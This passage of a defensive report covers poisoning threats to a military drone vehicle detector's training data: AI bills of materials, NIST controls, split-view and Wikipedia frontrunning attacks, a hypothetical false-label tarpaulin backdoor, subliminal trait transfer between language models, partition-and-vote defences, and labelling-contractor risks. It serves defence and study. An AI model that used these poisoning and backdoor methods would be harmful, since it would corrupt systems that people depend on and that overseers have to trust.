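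An AI BOM is partial evidence for both CM-8 and SR-4. The training job can generate one when it finishes, but CM-8 also requires a record of which servers run the model, and that information isn't available yet. A file that a contractor delivers once doesn't satisfy SR-4 either, because the organization must keep the record up to date. An assessor can ask for the AI BOM of the weights now on the server and check that the hashes match.

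### What the formats and official lists cover

Most organizations that exchange software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list a program's components, use either CycloneDX, from the software security non-profit OWASP, or SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both formats now have fields for AI. CycloneDX calls its AI version a machine-learning BOM, and SPDX 3.0 groups its extra fields into an AI profile and a Dataset profile.

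Governments have published lists of what to record. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued about 50 "minimum elements" for AI, a follow-up to BSI's concept paper *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners published a list for all software, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which has no AI-specific fields.

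| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 | G7 list | CISA list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and hash | Model component with hashes | AI package with hashes | Separate elements | General component fields |
| Base model | "Pedigree", which lists ancestors | Link to the ancestor | Part of the model description | No specific field |
| Training datasets | Listed in the model card or as data components | "Trained on" link to a dataset package | Ten dataset elements | None |
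| Collection and labelling | Data description, owners and stewards | Collection process, preprocessing, noise, sensor | Dataset provenance, including labelling | None |
| Training steps | "Formulation", which describes workflows | Training information and hyperparameters | Training properties | None |

SPDX describes datasets in more detail. For example, its sensor field could identify the drone's camera. Neither format has a dedicated field for the company that labelled the data, so the program and its contractor need to agree on where to record the company's name.

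The G7's list includes labelling but puts a model's ancestry in a general description with its capabilities and limitations. If a supplier writes that description as prose, software may not be able to search it reliably for a compromised base model. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) make ancestry a separate field. They also object that the G7 calls its elements "minimum" but not mandatory, and that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for suppliers to fill in consistently.

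CISA lets suppliers leave files that aren't code out of an SBOM. A supplier could therefore deliver an SBOM that meets all of CISA's elements without listing the detector's footage or labels.

### An entry for the vehicle detector

An AI BOM for April's detector might contain the following, with invented values and shortened hashes:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Vehicle detector, April release |
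| Weights | Two files, hashes 4e1b… and 9c70… |
| Base model | General object detector, version 2, hash a35e…, downloaded from the publisher on 14 January |
| Base model's training data | Unknown to the program; not disclosed by the publisher |
| Fine-tuning data | Drone frames, April version, 12,000 records, root hash 6b0f… |
| Earlier dataset | Drone frames, March version, 10,000 records, root hash c812… |
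| Labelling supplier | Contractor's legal name, batch numbers, version of the labelling instructions |
| Training code | Internal repository, version 7d49…; settings file, hash 03ea… |
| Fine-tuning steps | Load the base weights, train on the April frames, save as safetensors, sign |

The file would also need an SBOM for the detector's ordinary software, such as the library that loads the weights.

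The fourth row matters to the authorizing official even though it reports a gap. Leaving it out would suggest that the drone frames were the detector's only training data. CISA asks whoever writes an SBOM to distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. Here the program doesn't have the missing information, so asking again won't help, though the official could ask why the program chose that publisher.

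### Finding the systems that use a compromised model

Suppose the publisher announces in May that an intruder replaced its model file in January with one whose hash is a35e…. An administrator who searched the ground station for that hash would find nothing, because fine-tuning changed the detector's weights and therefore its hashes, but a search of the AI BOMs would find the detector, because its entry records the base model's hash.

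The same search might find a boat detector in another program. The search software then has to look for models built from the boat detector, because the bill of materials for a harbour-camera model might list only its immediate parent. The search produces a list of affected models, and the CM-8 inventories show which machines run them. The authorizing officials for those machines can then decide which models to suspend.

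The search works only if every program in the chain kept a record. If the boat detector's team listed no base model, the search would miss both the boat detector and the harbour cameras. Each record also needs more than a model's name because, as Friedman and Leiserson point out, different organizations may reuse or abbreviate the same name.

A match doesn't prove that the detector has the backdoor, because fine-tuning may have weakened it, as it did in the traffic-sign experiment of Gu and colleagues. The absence of a match can also mislead. For ordinary software, CISA expects an organization to be able to rule out a vulnerability if the SBOM doesn't list the vulnerable component. The program couldn't do the same for a compromised public image collection, because it doesn't know what data the base model's publisher used.

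### Why a poisoned dataset looks normal

If the April frames included the labeller's false tarpaulin labels, the AI BOM's entries for the dataset would still be correct, and the program would have no clean copy to hash for comparison.

If investigators later found the false labels, the hash would help them find every model trained on that version. An AI BOM can therefore show that a dataset matches one already known to be poisoned.

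The G7's field for statistical properties comes closest to describing the quality of the data. The program could use it to record how many trucks, cars and armoured vehicles appear in each month's labels, and investigate any sudden fall in trucks. But 200 poisoned frames would be only 1.7% of the April dataset, and the number of trucks on a road probably varies by more than that from month to month, so the counts might not reveal the poisoning.

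### How complete the records on public hubs are

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AI BOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. They used an OWASP tool that reads a model's public page and files, writes a CycloneDX record and scores the record out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

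| Category | Maximum points | Average share filled in | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic details, such as name, version and licence | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model card, including datasets and limitations | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

The average points add up to about 57, and penalties for missing fields account for the rest of the difference. A reader learns little about the publisher from the first 20 points, which cover items such as the record's serial number and format version. The model card category is the most relevant to poisoning but the least complete. Only 39% of the records named a training dataset, and 25% gave hyperparameters (training settings). Almost every record had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions had any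 real content.

The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Three of the five metadata fields were empty in nearly every record. The tool writes CycloneDX, but the names of those three fields match fields in SPDX's AI profile, so publishers may never have had an obvious place to enter that information.

Erfan and colleagues measured whether fields were filled in, not whether the contents were true, so a publisher who names the wrong dataset gets the same credit as one who names the right one. Their figures therefore don't measure how often an AI BOM would lead an investigator to the wrong dataset or base model.

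A tool that runs during training has access to more information. *AIGen* (2026) describes a generator that collects settings and results from the training software and uses a language model to write the descriptive fields. In a preliminary test on eight open-source projects, its developers rated 59% of 124 fields as perfect and another 32% as good, meaning they had minor omissions. They consistently rated the fields that came directly from the training software as perfect.

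Eight projects are too few to predict how the tool would perform on a military system, and the developers evaluated the tool themselves. Still, the result suggests it would be sensible for the vehicle detector's training job to record hashes, settings and code versions automatically, and for a person to confirm who labelled the frames and where the footage came from.

### What federal rules require

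DoD's tailoring guide says a model's evidence should include an SBOM consistent with memorandum M-22-18 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). But OMB rescinded that memorandum and a companion, M-23-16, on 23 January 2026.

M-22-18 was a weak basis for requiring SBOMs in any case, because it left each agency to decide whether to ask for one. According to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026), it mainly required agencies to obtain a signed form from software producers attesting to their own security practices.

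The replacement is M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, in which OMB director Vought (2026) wrote that the old process "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set assurance policies that match their risks. They may write contracts that require an SBOM on request, but they don't have to. The memorandum doesn't mention datasets or model weights.

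DoD's guide was never binding on this point, so the program can keep asking for an SBOM, but it should no longer cite M-22-18 as the reason. It should also ask for more than an SBOM. The G7's list is voluntary, and the NSA-led guidance to require AI BOMs is only advice, so the contract has to create the obligation. Friedman and Leiserson offer sample wording requiring a contractor to keep an inventory of software, models, datasets, tools and services, detailed enough to assess new risks quickly. For the detector, the program would need to add labels and labelling suppliers to that list by name.

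Friedman and Leiserson want the government to go further by issuing an official list of minimum elements within 540 days and a contract rule 180 days after that. Even on that schedule, the requirement would take about two years to reach new contracts. Friedman led the federal government's work on SBOMs for years, so he is an advocate as well as an expert, but he and Leiserson are frank in their memo about what AI BOMs can't do.

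### Secrecy, stale records and paperwork

Many of the companies behind the largest commercial models treat their training data and model ancestry as trade secrets, so the information most useful for tracing poisoning is often missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson argue that suppliers should record what is missing, and that buyers who see this may press for more openness. A buyer could also accept a certification or an outside assessment of specific facts, such as whether the data came from a prohibited source, without seeing the full bill of materials.

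That reply works better with a paid supplier than with the publisher of an open-weight model. The drone program has no contract with the publisher and little leverage over it. The program can choose a better-documented model, if one performs well enough, or present the gap to the authorizing official as residual risk.

AI BOMs also go out of date. CISA calls for a new SBOM with every release, which for the detector means every month. The training job can produce each AI BOM and include the hashes of the new weights, so nobody should write them by hand. If the server refuses to load weights whose hashes aren't in a current AI BOM, a forgotten AI BOM update will stop the release instead of going unnoticed. Keeping an AI BOM current is harder for systems that fetch new documents or call outside services while they run. Friedman and Leiserson concede that an AI BOM can't capture the state of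 such a system at a given moment.

OMB's complaint about paperwork also applies to AI BOMs, because an AI BOM doesn't protect anything if nobody searches it. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says that an AI BOM needs to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. A program with little time should first record the base model's hash, the dataset versions and the labelling supplier, because it will need to search those after an incident. It can add fields such as system uptime later.

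A supplier can also sign a false entry. For software, CISA suggests using analysis tools that can find components missing from the list. But the detector's weights contain no readable list of the frames used to train it, so checking the dataset entries would take evidence collected during training.

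## Can controls on data sources keep poisoned records out?

Source controls keep out records from unapproved suppliers, records in the wrong format and records that changed after approval. A poisoned record that arrives in the right format from an approved source can still get through, although filters catch some of these. Training many models on separate parts of the data can guarantee that a small number of poisoned records won't change an answer, but it lowers accuracy.

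### What SI-10 counts as valid

SI-10 requires an organization to check that inputs are valid. NIST's discussion, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-10*, gives the example of a field that accepts numbers from 1 to 100, where "387" and "abc" would be invalid. For training data, the program has to write its own rules. Suppose each of the vehicle detector's records holds a frame and a list of boxes, and each box has a position, a size and one of three vehicle types. A validity check would treat these records as follows:

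| Record | Result of the check | Effect on the detector |
|---|---|---|
| A box that extends past the edge of the frame | Rejected | None |
| A box with the type "lorry", which isn't on the list | Rejected | None |
| An empty road with no boxes | Accepted | Useful training data |
| A truck under an orange tarpaulin with no boxes | Accepted | Teaches the backdoor |

The last two records have the same form. NIST's discussion mentions semantics as well as syntax, so an assessor could argue that a false label is invalid. But to check the label, someone would have to look at the frame and decide what it shows, which is the job the program hired the contractor to do.

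The check is still worth having, because a month of wrongly scaled boxes could ruin the detector even without an attacker. However, STIGViewer's *Information Input Validation* shows that SI-10 has a blank like the one in SI-7, so the control covers training records only if the program lists them.

SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources "and/or" approved formats, according to myctrl.tools' *SI-10(5) Restrict Inputs To Trusted Sources And Approved Formats*. A program could therefore satisfy the enhancement by specifying only formats, without restricting its sources. The enhancement also applies only to the inputs the program listed under SI-10. The security plan should list training records under SI-10 and specify both sources and formats under SI-10(5).

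The organization also has to define a source carefully. "The labelling contractor" is too loose if anyone with the contractor's password can upload a batch, so a signed batch from a named account is better. A website's address is a particularly poor definition because the address can change owners.

### How a listed picture can change before download

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit such a change. The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, because storing and redistributing the images would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. Each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list is published.

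People rent domain names, and when they stop paying, anyone else can rent the name and put a different picture at the old address. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer saw one picture and the user gets another. The attacker can't change the caption, because it is in the maintainer's list.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset studied for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.10% of COYO-700M, another public dataset. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released, because some of the domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting addresses.

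To test whether this would be enough to do harm, Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on LAION-400M after replacing 1,000 pictures (0.00025%) in their own copy. All 1,000 came from domains that an attacker could have bought for a total of $1,000. The attack succeeded in 60% of attempts to make the model misclassify a chosen picture and in more than 90% of attempts to make a safety filter classify a harmless picture as unsafe.

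The researchers also bought six expired domains from each dataset and counted the requests for missing pictures. Over six months they logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served only an error message. They then looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), they found only one domain with a new owner and altered pictures, and it was showing advertisements. They found no such domain in LAION-400M.

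Wikipedia has a different weakness, because developers train on snapshots that it makes on the 1st and 20th of each month by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied gets the edit into the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues, who call this frontrunning, could predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes in most cases. They made no edits themselves, but estimated from past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. They expect limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive accounts to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

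The vehicle detector's exposure is mostly indirect. The program's footage never passes through the public web, but the base model's publisher may well have trained on web pictures. The program can use SI-10(5) to decide whose weights it accepts, but not to control what the publisher downloaded before the program existed.

### What hashes fixed and what they threw away

To counter split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues propose that the maintainer publish a SHA-256 hash of each picture and that the user's software discard any picture with a different hash. This keeps out pictures substituted after listing, but a hash can't catch a picture that an attacker poisoned before the maintainer hashed it.

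The check also discards many good pictures. CC3M listed 3.3 million pictures in 2018. By 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who enforced the hashes would have lost 1.8 million pictures, or 62% of those still online. Most had presumably changed for ordinary reasons, such as a website resizing its images. A perceptual hash, which stays much the same when a picture is resized or compressed, would keep more of them. But an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match a perceptual hash, so the researchers advise against relying on one.

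A program that wants to add public aerial photographs to its own footage can avoid most of this loss by downloading the pictures once, reviewing them, hashing its own copies and training only on those. Later changes to the pictures on the web then don't affect the training data.

Maintainers have partly adopted the remedy. By the paper's 2024 version, six datasets came with image hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool. But three datasets released after the researchers' first warning (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes.

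Publishing hashes helps only if users check them. Two older collections of face pictures, PubFig and FaceScrub, already had hashes, but of the six popular download scripts examined for each, only one could verify them. An assessor for a federal program should therefore test the download job with a deliberately altered picture instead of accepting a list of hashes as evidence.

### The advice from NSA and its partners

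In May 2025, NSA issued a data security sheet with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The sheet draws heavily on Carlini and colleagues' work, repeats their cost estimates and gives separate advice for three kinds of dataset. The last column of the table below adds what an attacker could still do.

| Dataset | Advice | Remaining opportunity |
|---|---|---|
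| List of web addresses, such as LAION-2B | Hash every item, discard mismatches and recheck the list periodically | Poison an item before the first hash |
| Snapshot of a site that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia | Copy articles in random order, or freeze edits until someone has reviewed them | Make a subtle edit that reviewers accept |
| General web crawl | Trust a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many sites | Publish the pair on many sites |

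Delaying Wikipedia edits before they enter a snapshot helps catch crude tampering. Carlini and colleagues estimate that holding edits for a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. As of May 2025, NSA still described Wikipedia snapshots as being taken at known times. Web crawls have no trusted original to compare against, and NSA advises organizations not to use crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

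NSA also wants dataset and model providers to certify that their products contain no *known* compromised data. That would help buyers learn who is affected once an attack is discovered, but a provider that has never looked for poison could truthfully sign. A contract could instead require the provider to disclose which checks it ran and their results, as NSA recommends for filtering methods.

Some of the sheet's other advice is outdated or needs qualifying. It suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples, but the 250-document result that Souly and colleagues published later that year showed how little this can achieve. It also says that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from data drift (ordinary changes in incoming data), while abrupt changes are more likely to come from an attack. But an adversary who paints patterns on sheds over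 several months would cause a slow change, and a dormant backdoor might cause none.

### What filters catch

NSA recommends running anomaly detection, software that flags records unlike the rest, before training. This should catch corrupted frames or a batch with randomly assigned labels. The tarpaulin records are harder to catch because each is an ordinary road scene with an ordinary empty list of boxes. Models generally learn poisoned samples easily, so filters that remove hard-to-learn records may keep the poison and discard clean but unusual frames.

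The program can make its filter more useful by comparing each label with a prediction. For example, it could run an older, trusted detector on the new frames and have a person review every frame where the detector finds a truck but the label lists none. This would probably expose the tarpaulin labels in the first month. It wouldn't work if the older detector had already learned the backdoor, or if it missed the trucks because its training data had none under tarpaulins.

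Deduplication removes repeated records, so it would stop an attacker who copied one poisoned frame 200 times, but not one who falsified the labels on 200 different scenes. It also needs careful settings for drone video, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. NSA recommends it mainly to stop accidental duplicates from distorting a model, not to defend against poisoning.

NSA calls filtering training data "a best-effort endeavor" and says it can't yet prescribe precise methods, particularly for web-scale data. Later experiments on language models have shown why even reading the records carefully may not be enough.

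### A trait hidden in number sequences

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter instructs a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter deletes any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The experimenter then fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

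A person reviewing those records would find no mentions of cats to remove, and every record would satisfy a strict format rule under SI-10. Tightening the rule might not help. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect and found that the effect was stronger when the teacher had a smaller range of possible answers.

The effect also occurs with ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler and He (2026) used a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal to paraphrase sentences on other subjects. Training on the paraphrases raised the student's preference for that animal by as much as 19 percentage points, even after aggressive filtering to ensure that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The preference also transferred when the sentences expressed dislike of the animal. *Subliminal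 Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred backdoors this way, which is more serious than transferring a preference for an animal.

However, a trait usually passes from teacher to student only when both come from the same base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes this as the most consistent case, but cites recent work in which a trait passed between different models when the teacher's questions covered a wide range of subjects. Some models don't show the effect. For instance, Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1.

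The method of fine-tuning matters too. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are two narrow matrices, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how complex the change can be. In one experiment, the teacher model was biased toward wolves, and the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 1.0% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the weights instead of using LoRA.

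The student also had to see a similar prompt in training and testing. Those figures come from tests with the model's default opening instruction, which the student had also seen in training. Without it, the 50.4% at rank 32 fell to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA settings and context. Their evidence is strong for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them.

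One defence did work in earlier research that Nief and colleagues cite. Schrodi and colleagues found the points in the number lists where the teacher and the student would have made different predictions, and the effect vanished when they excluded those points from training. A defender needs access to both models to do this, so the defence wouldn't help a program that bought the data from a supplier who doesn't say what generated it.

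Most of this research concerns language models, so it is weak evidence about the vehicle detector. The program should watch for cases where the contractor uses another model to draw the boxes and a person only approves them. If that model came from the same base as the detector, the labels might carry something that no reviewer could see. The program should at least record which model produced which labels.

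### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Filters try to find the poison. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, accept that some will get through and limit how much it can do. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute a number from each training record and use it to assign the record to one of k groups. The assignment depends only on the record itself, so an attacker who adds one record can't move the others.
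2. Train a separate model on each group, with a fixed order of records and a fixed random seed, so that the same group always produces the same model.
3. Give each new image to all k models.
4. Report the answer with the most votes.

An added record goes into one group and can therefore change only one model's vote. The vote itself then shows how many poisoned records the answer can withstand. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the number is

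ρ = (n₁ − n₂) / 2, rounded down

Suppose the drone program trains 50 models to classify a vehicle in a cropped picture. For one picture, 36 vote "truck", 10 vote "car" and four vote "armoured vehicle". The margin is 26, so ρ is 13. In the worst case, 13 inserted records each turn one "truck" vote into a "car" vote, which leaves both labels with 23 votes. "Truck" still wins if the program's rule for ties favours it. Otherwise, the answer can withstand only 12 inserted records.

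These figures apply to inserted or deleted records. Altering an existing record changes its number and may move it to another group, so this can affect both the model that lost the original and the one that gained the altered version. A tolerance of 13 insertions therefore corresponds to only six alterations. For attackers who change only labels, Levine and Feizi have a variant that assigns groups by image alone. Each false label then affects one model, so the answer can withstand 13 (or 12) of them.

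If the program's data already contains up to 13 inserted records, a vote of 36 to 10 also proves that the models would have given the same answer without them. The vote doesn't prove that the answer is right, because models trained on clean data also make mistakes.

The method also covers backdoors, since the program can take the vote on a picture that contains the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data. A tarpaulin that hides the whole truck wouldn't meet that condition, because the models might miss the truck even without poisoning.

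### What the guarantee costs

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, so it is less accurate than one trained on everything. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10). "Records withstood" is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still had a correct, guaranteed answer.

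| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Records withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
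| Small photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Using more models can, in principle, increase the number of poisoned records the system withstands, since k models can never withstand more than k/2. But with too many models, each becomes too inaccurate for their predictions to agree, and the guarantee shrinks. For the small photographs, the guarantee covers nine records out of 50,000, or 0.018% of the data, and the system that provides it is wrong about three times in ten.

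The variant for false labels does much better because every model can learn from all of the images and only the labels are split. With 400 models, it classified 95.8% of the traffic signs correctly, and for half of the test images it withstood 176 false training labels. It assumes that the images are trustworthy, which fits the case of a dishonest labeller but not that of the adversary who paints patterns on sheds.

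These limits are severe for the drone program. To withstand 200 false labels, it would need at least 400 models, each trained on only 30 of the April set's 12,000 labelled frames. Training them needn't take much more computing than training one model on all the frames, since each handles a small share, but the ground station would have to run all 400 on every image. The tests also used classifiers, which give one answer per picture. A detector can report any number of boxes, so the program would need a rule for deciding when two models have found the same vehicle.

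Later work has improved the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) assigns each record to several models in a planned pattern, which gives stronger guarantees. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, with the most data-efficient learning method, both versions come within a constant factor of the best possible defence. If its unproven conjecture is true, large improvements will have to come from models that learn more from less data.

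A program could strengthen this defence by grouping records by flight or by labeller instead of by frame. If all of one labeller's frames go to a single model, that labeller controls only one vote out of 50, however many labels they falsify. The program has to record who labelled each frame in a way the labeller can't change, and each model trains on less varied data. NSA also recommends combining several distinct models, but the benefit depends on keeping their training data separate, because 50 models trained on the same poisoned frames can all learn the same backdoor.

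SP 800-53 doesn't require anything like this vote. The closest control is SI-22, which calls for an alternative source of information when the main one is corrupted, but somebody has to notice the corruption first. SR-3(1), which calls for a diverse set of suppliers, would support buying labels from several companies and keeping their work in separate groups.

The vote also protects only against poison in the data that the program splits. If all 50 models start from the same downloaded weights, and those weights have a backdoor from the publisher's training data, all 50 may vote for the attacker's answer.

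## How do the controls reach data-labelling contractors?

A program applies the controls to a labelling contractor by writing them into the contract. The controls don't automatically extend to subcontractors, because none of NIST's baselines include SR-3(3), the enhancement that requires subcontracts to contain the same controls. Someone also has to check the labels, since a vetted worker on an approved platform can still enter false ones. The usual checks work well against one dishonest labeller but poorly against several who work together.

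### Who labels military data

The closest real counterpart to the vehicle detector's labelling contract is Sequoia, run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the military and intelligence agencies. NGA (2024) called it the agency's largest labelling effort to date. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia startup, won it in September 2025. The contract has a three-year base period, a four-year option and a ceiling of $708 million. The labels support Maven, a program that uses computer vision to detect and track objects in imagery.

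Enabled Intelligence shares the work with BAE Systems, Vantor (formerly Maxar Intelligence), Whiteboard Federal "and others", according to a company announcement quoted in Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*. In August 2026 it added Seekr, an AI company, as a subcontractor across its national security work. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, Seekr will build AI agents to speed up labelling and quality checks. A program that orders labels through Sequoia should therefore ask which companies and software will produce them.

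Scale AI labels military imagery under a separate agreement with DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DoD raised the agreement's ceiling from $100 million to $500 million in May 2026, eight months after the award (Washington Technology, *DOD grows Scale AI agreement to $500M*, 2026). Annotators at the company's centre in St. Louis label ordinary, infrared and radar images (Harris, *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, 2026). Any DoD component can start a project without a new competition. The agreement is an "other transaction", a type of deal exempt from most federal procurement rules, so a component can't assume it contains the usual security clauses.

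Both companies present their defence labelling as specialist work, and neither account mentions overseas workers. However, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found $17 million in US military contracts for language data awarded between 2005 and 2020 to Appen, an Australian company that recruits gig workers worldwide (*Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military*, Pulitzer Center, 2026). Appen was a subcontractor on some of these contracts. One worker interviewed had transcribed Somali recordings while living in a Kenyan refugee camp. He didn't know who the client was, and the reporters couldn't establish whether his tasks were military.

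Gig workers have labelled imagery too. In *Done Data Work?*, Kauffman (2026) describes labelling satellite and aerial pictures on Amazon Mechanical Turk for GeoHIVE, which belonged to Maxar. At first she marked wildlife and solar panels. Later tasks involved marking border crossings in a desert, at 25 to 65 cents for a set of 10 to 15 pictures. She stopped because she suspected a government purpose, though she couldn't confirm it. Her account suggests that hiding the client's name is weak protection, since a hostile worker could have drawn the same conclusion from the pictures and kept labelling.

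### Where each control stops

DoD policy is stricter than the baselines on this point. DoD's tailoring guide says organizations must hold their suppliers to the same security standards as the organization that uses the AI system, and it recommends putting cybersecurity standards in contract language. The main controls for contractors are SR-3, SR-8, SA-9 and PS-7, which NIST includes in all three baselines, and SR-6 and AC-5, which it includes at moderate and high impact.

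| Control | What it requires, applied to the labelling contractor | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| SR-3 | A process for finding and fixing supply chain weaknesses | The contractor's terms don't bind a subcontractor unless the program adds SR-3(3) |
| SR-6 | Regular reviews of the contractor's risks | The program may review how the contractor vets subcontractors without examining any of them |
| SR-8 | An agreement on notification, for example of compromises | The subcontractor has no agreement with the program |
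| SA-9 | Compliance with the program's security requirements, with monitoring | The program can't monitor a platform it doesn't know about |
| PS-7 | Personnel rules for outside workers, and notice when someone with credentials or system access leaves | A subcontractor's labellers may never have had the program's credentials |
| AC-5 | Separate people for duties that one person shouldn't combine | A subcontractor may label the frames and approve its own labels |

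Suppose the vehicle detector's contractor falls behind in April and sends 3,000 of the 12,000 frames to a subcontractor with its own labelling website. One of the subcontractor's labellers sells his login to a stranger. The subcontractor notices three weeks later and closes the account, but doesn't tell the contractor, because nothing requires it to.

An assessor could still mark every control in the table as satisfied. The contractor has a supply chain process and passed its review in January. It has signed a notification agreement and has nothing to report. PS-7 requires no notice about the labeller, who had no access to the program's systems. The contractor's reviewers approved the batches, which satisfies AC-5 on paper, but they checked only a sample.

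To close these gaps, the program could require its approval before any labelling moves to another company, and require every company in the chain to report to it directly. It should also list the events to report, because SR-8 mentions supply chain compromises, and a manager who fires someone for false labels may think of that as a quality problem instead. The list should include false labelling, shared accounts, and unexplained changes to the labelling instructions.

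Requiring everyone to label on a platform the program controls would do more than extra paperwork. Each labeller would need an individual account, PS-7's notice requirement would apply when one left, and the program could see who drew each box. SA-9(5), which lets an organization restrict the location of processing, data and services, could support a rule against overseas work. The program would have to write the rule to cover where labellers log in from, because people anywhere can view images stored on a server in Virginia.

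Separation of duties is also difficult when few companies do this work. Taylor (2025), in *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar*, reported that Vantor, then called Maxar, was working with Enabled Intelligence to validate its object-detection models for another NGA contract, Luno A. The two companies are now partners on Sequoia. This doesn't show a conflict of interest, and different staff may do the two jobs. But a program that buys labels from one partner and validation from the other should ask whether the same people, instructions or reference labels were used for both. Seekr's agents raise the same concern, because if one underlying model both draws and checks the boxes, the check may miss the same trucks that the labelling missed.

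### Security failures at labelling firms

*Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes a Business Insider investigation that found Scale had left confidential training materials for those three clients in openly accessible Google Docs. Outsiders could edit some of the files, which makes this an integrity problem as well as a leak. If someone rewrote labelling instructions to exclude covered vehicles, for instance, honest labellers following them would all produce the same false labels.

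The larger incident involved Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company had confirmed a breach. The attackers got in through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, an open-source library, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of data, but it's unclear how much of that was annotated (Kannegieter, *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*).

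PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that lawsuits allege the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. Mercor calls the claims speculative. If the allegation is true, the stolen material might help someone impersonate a vetted labeller, which would undermine the background checks that a program requires under PS-7.

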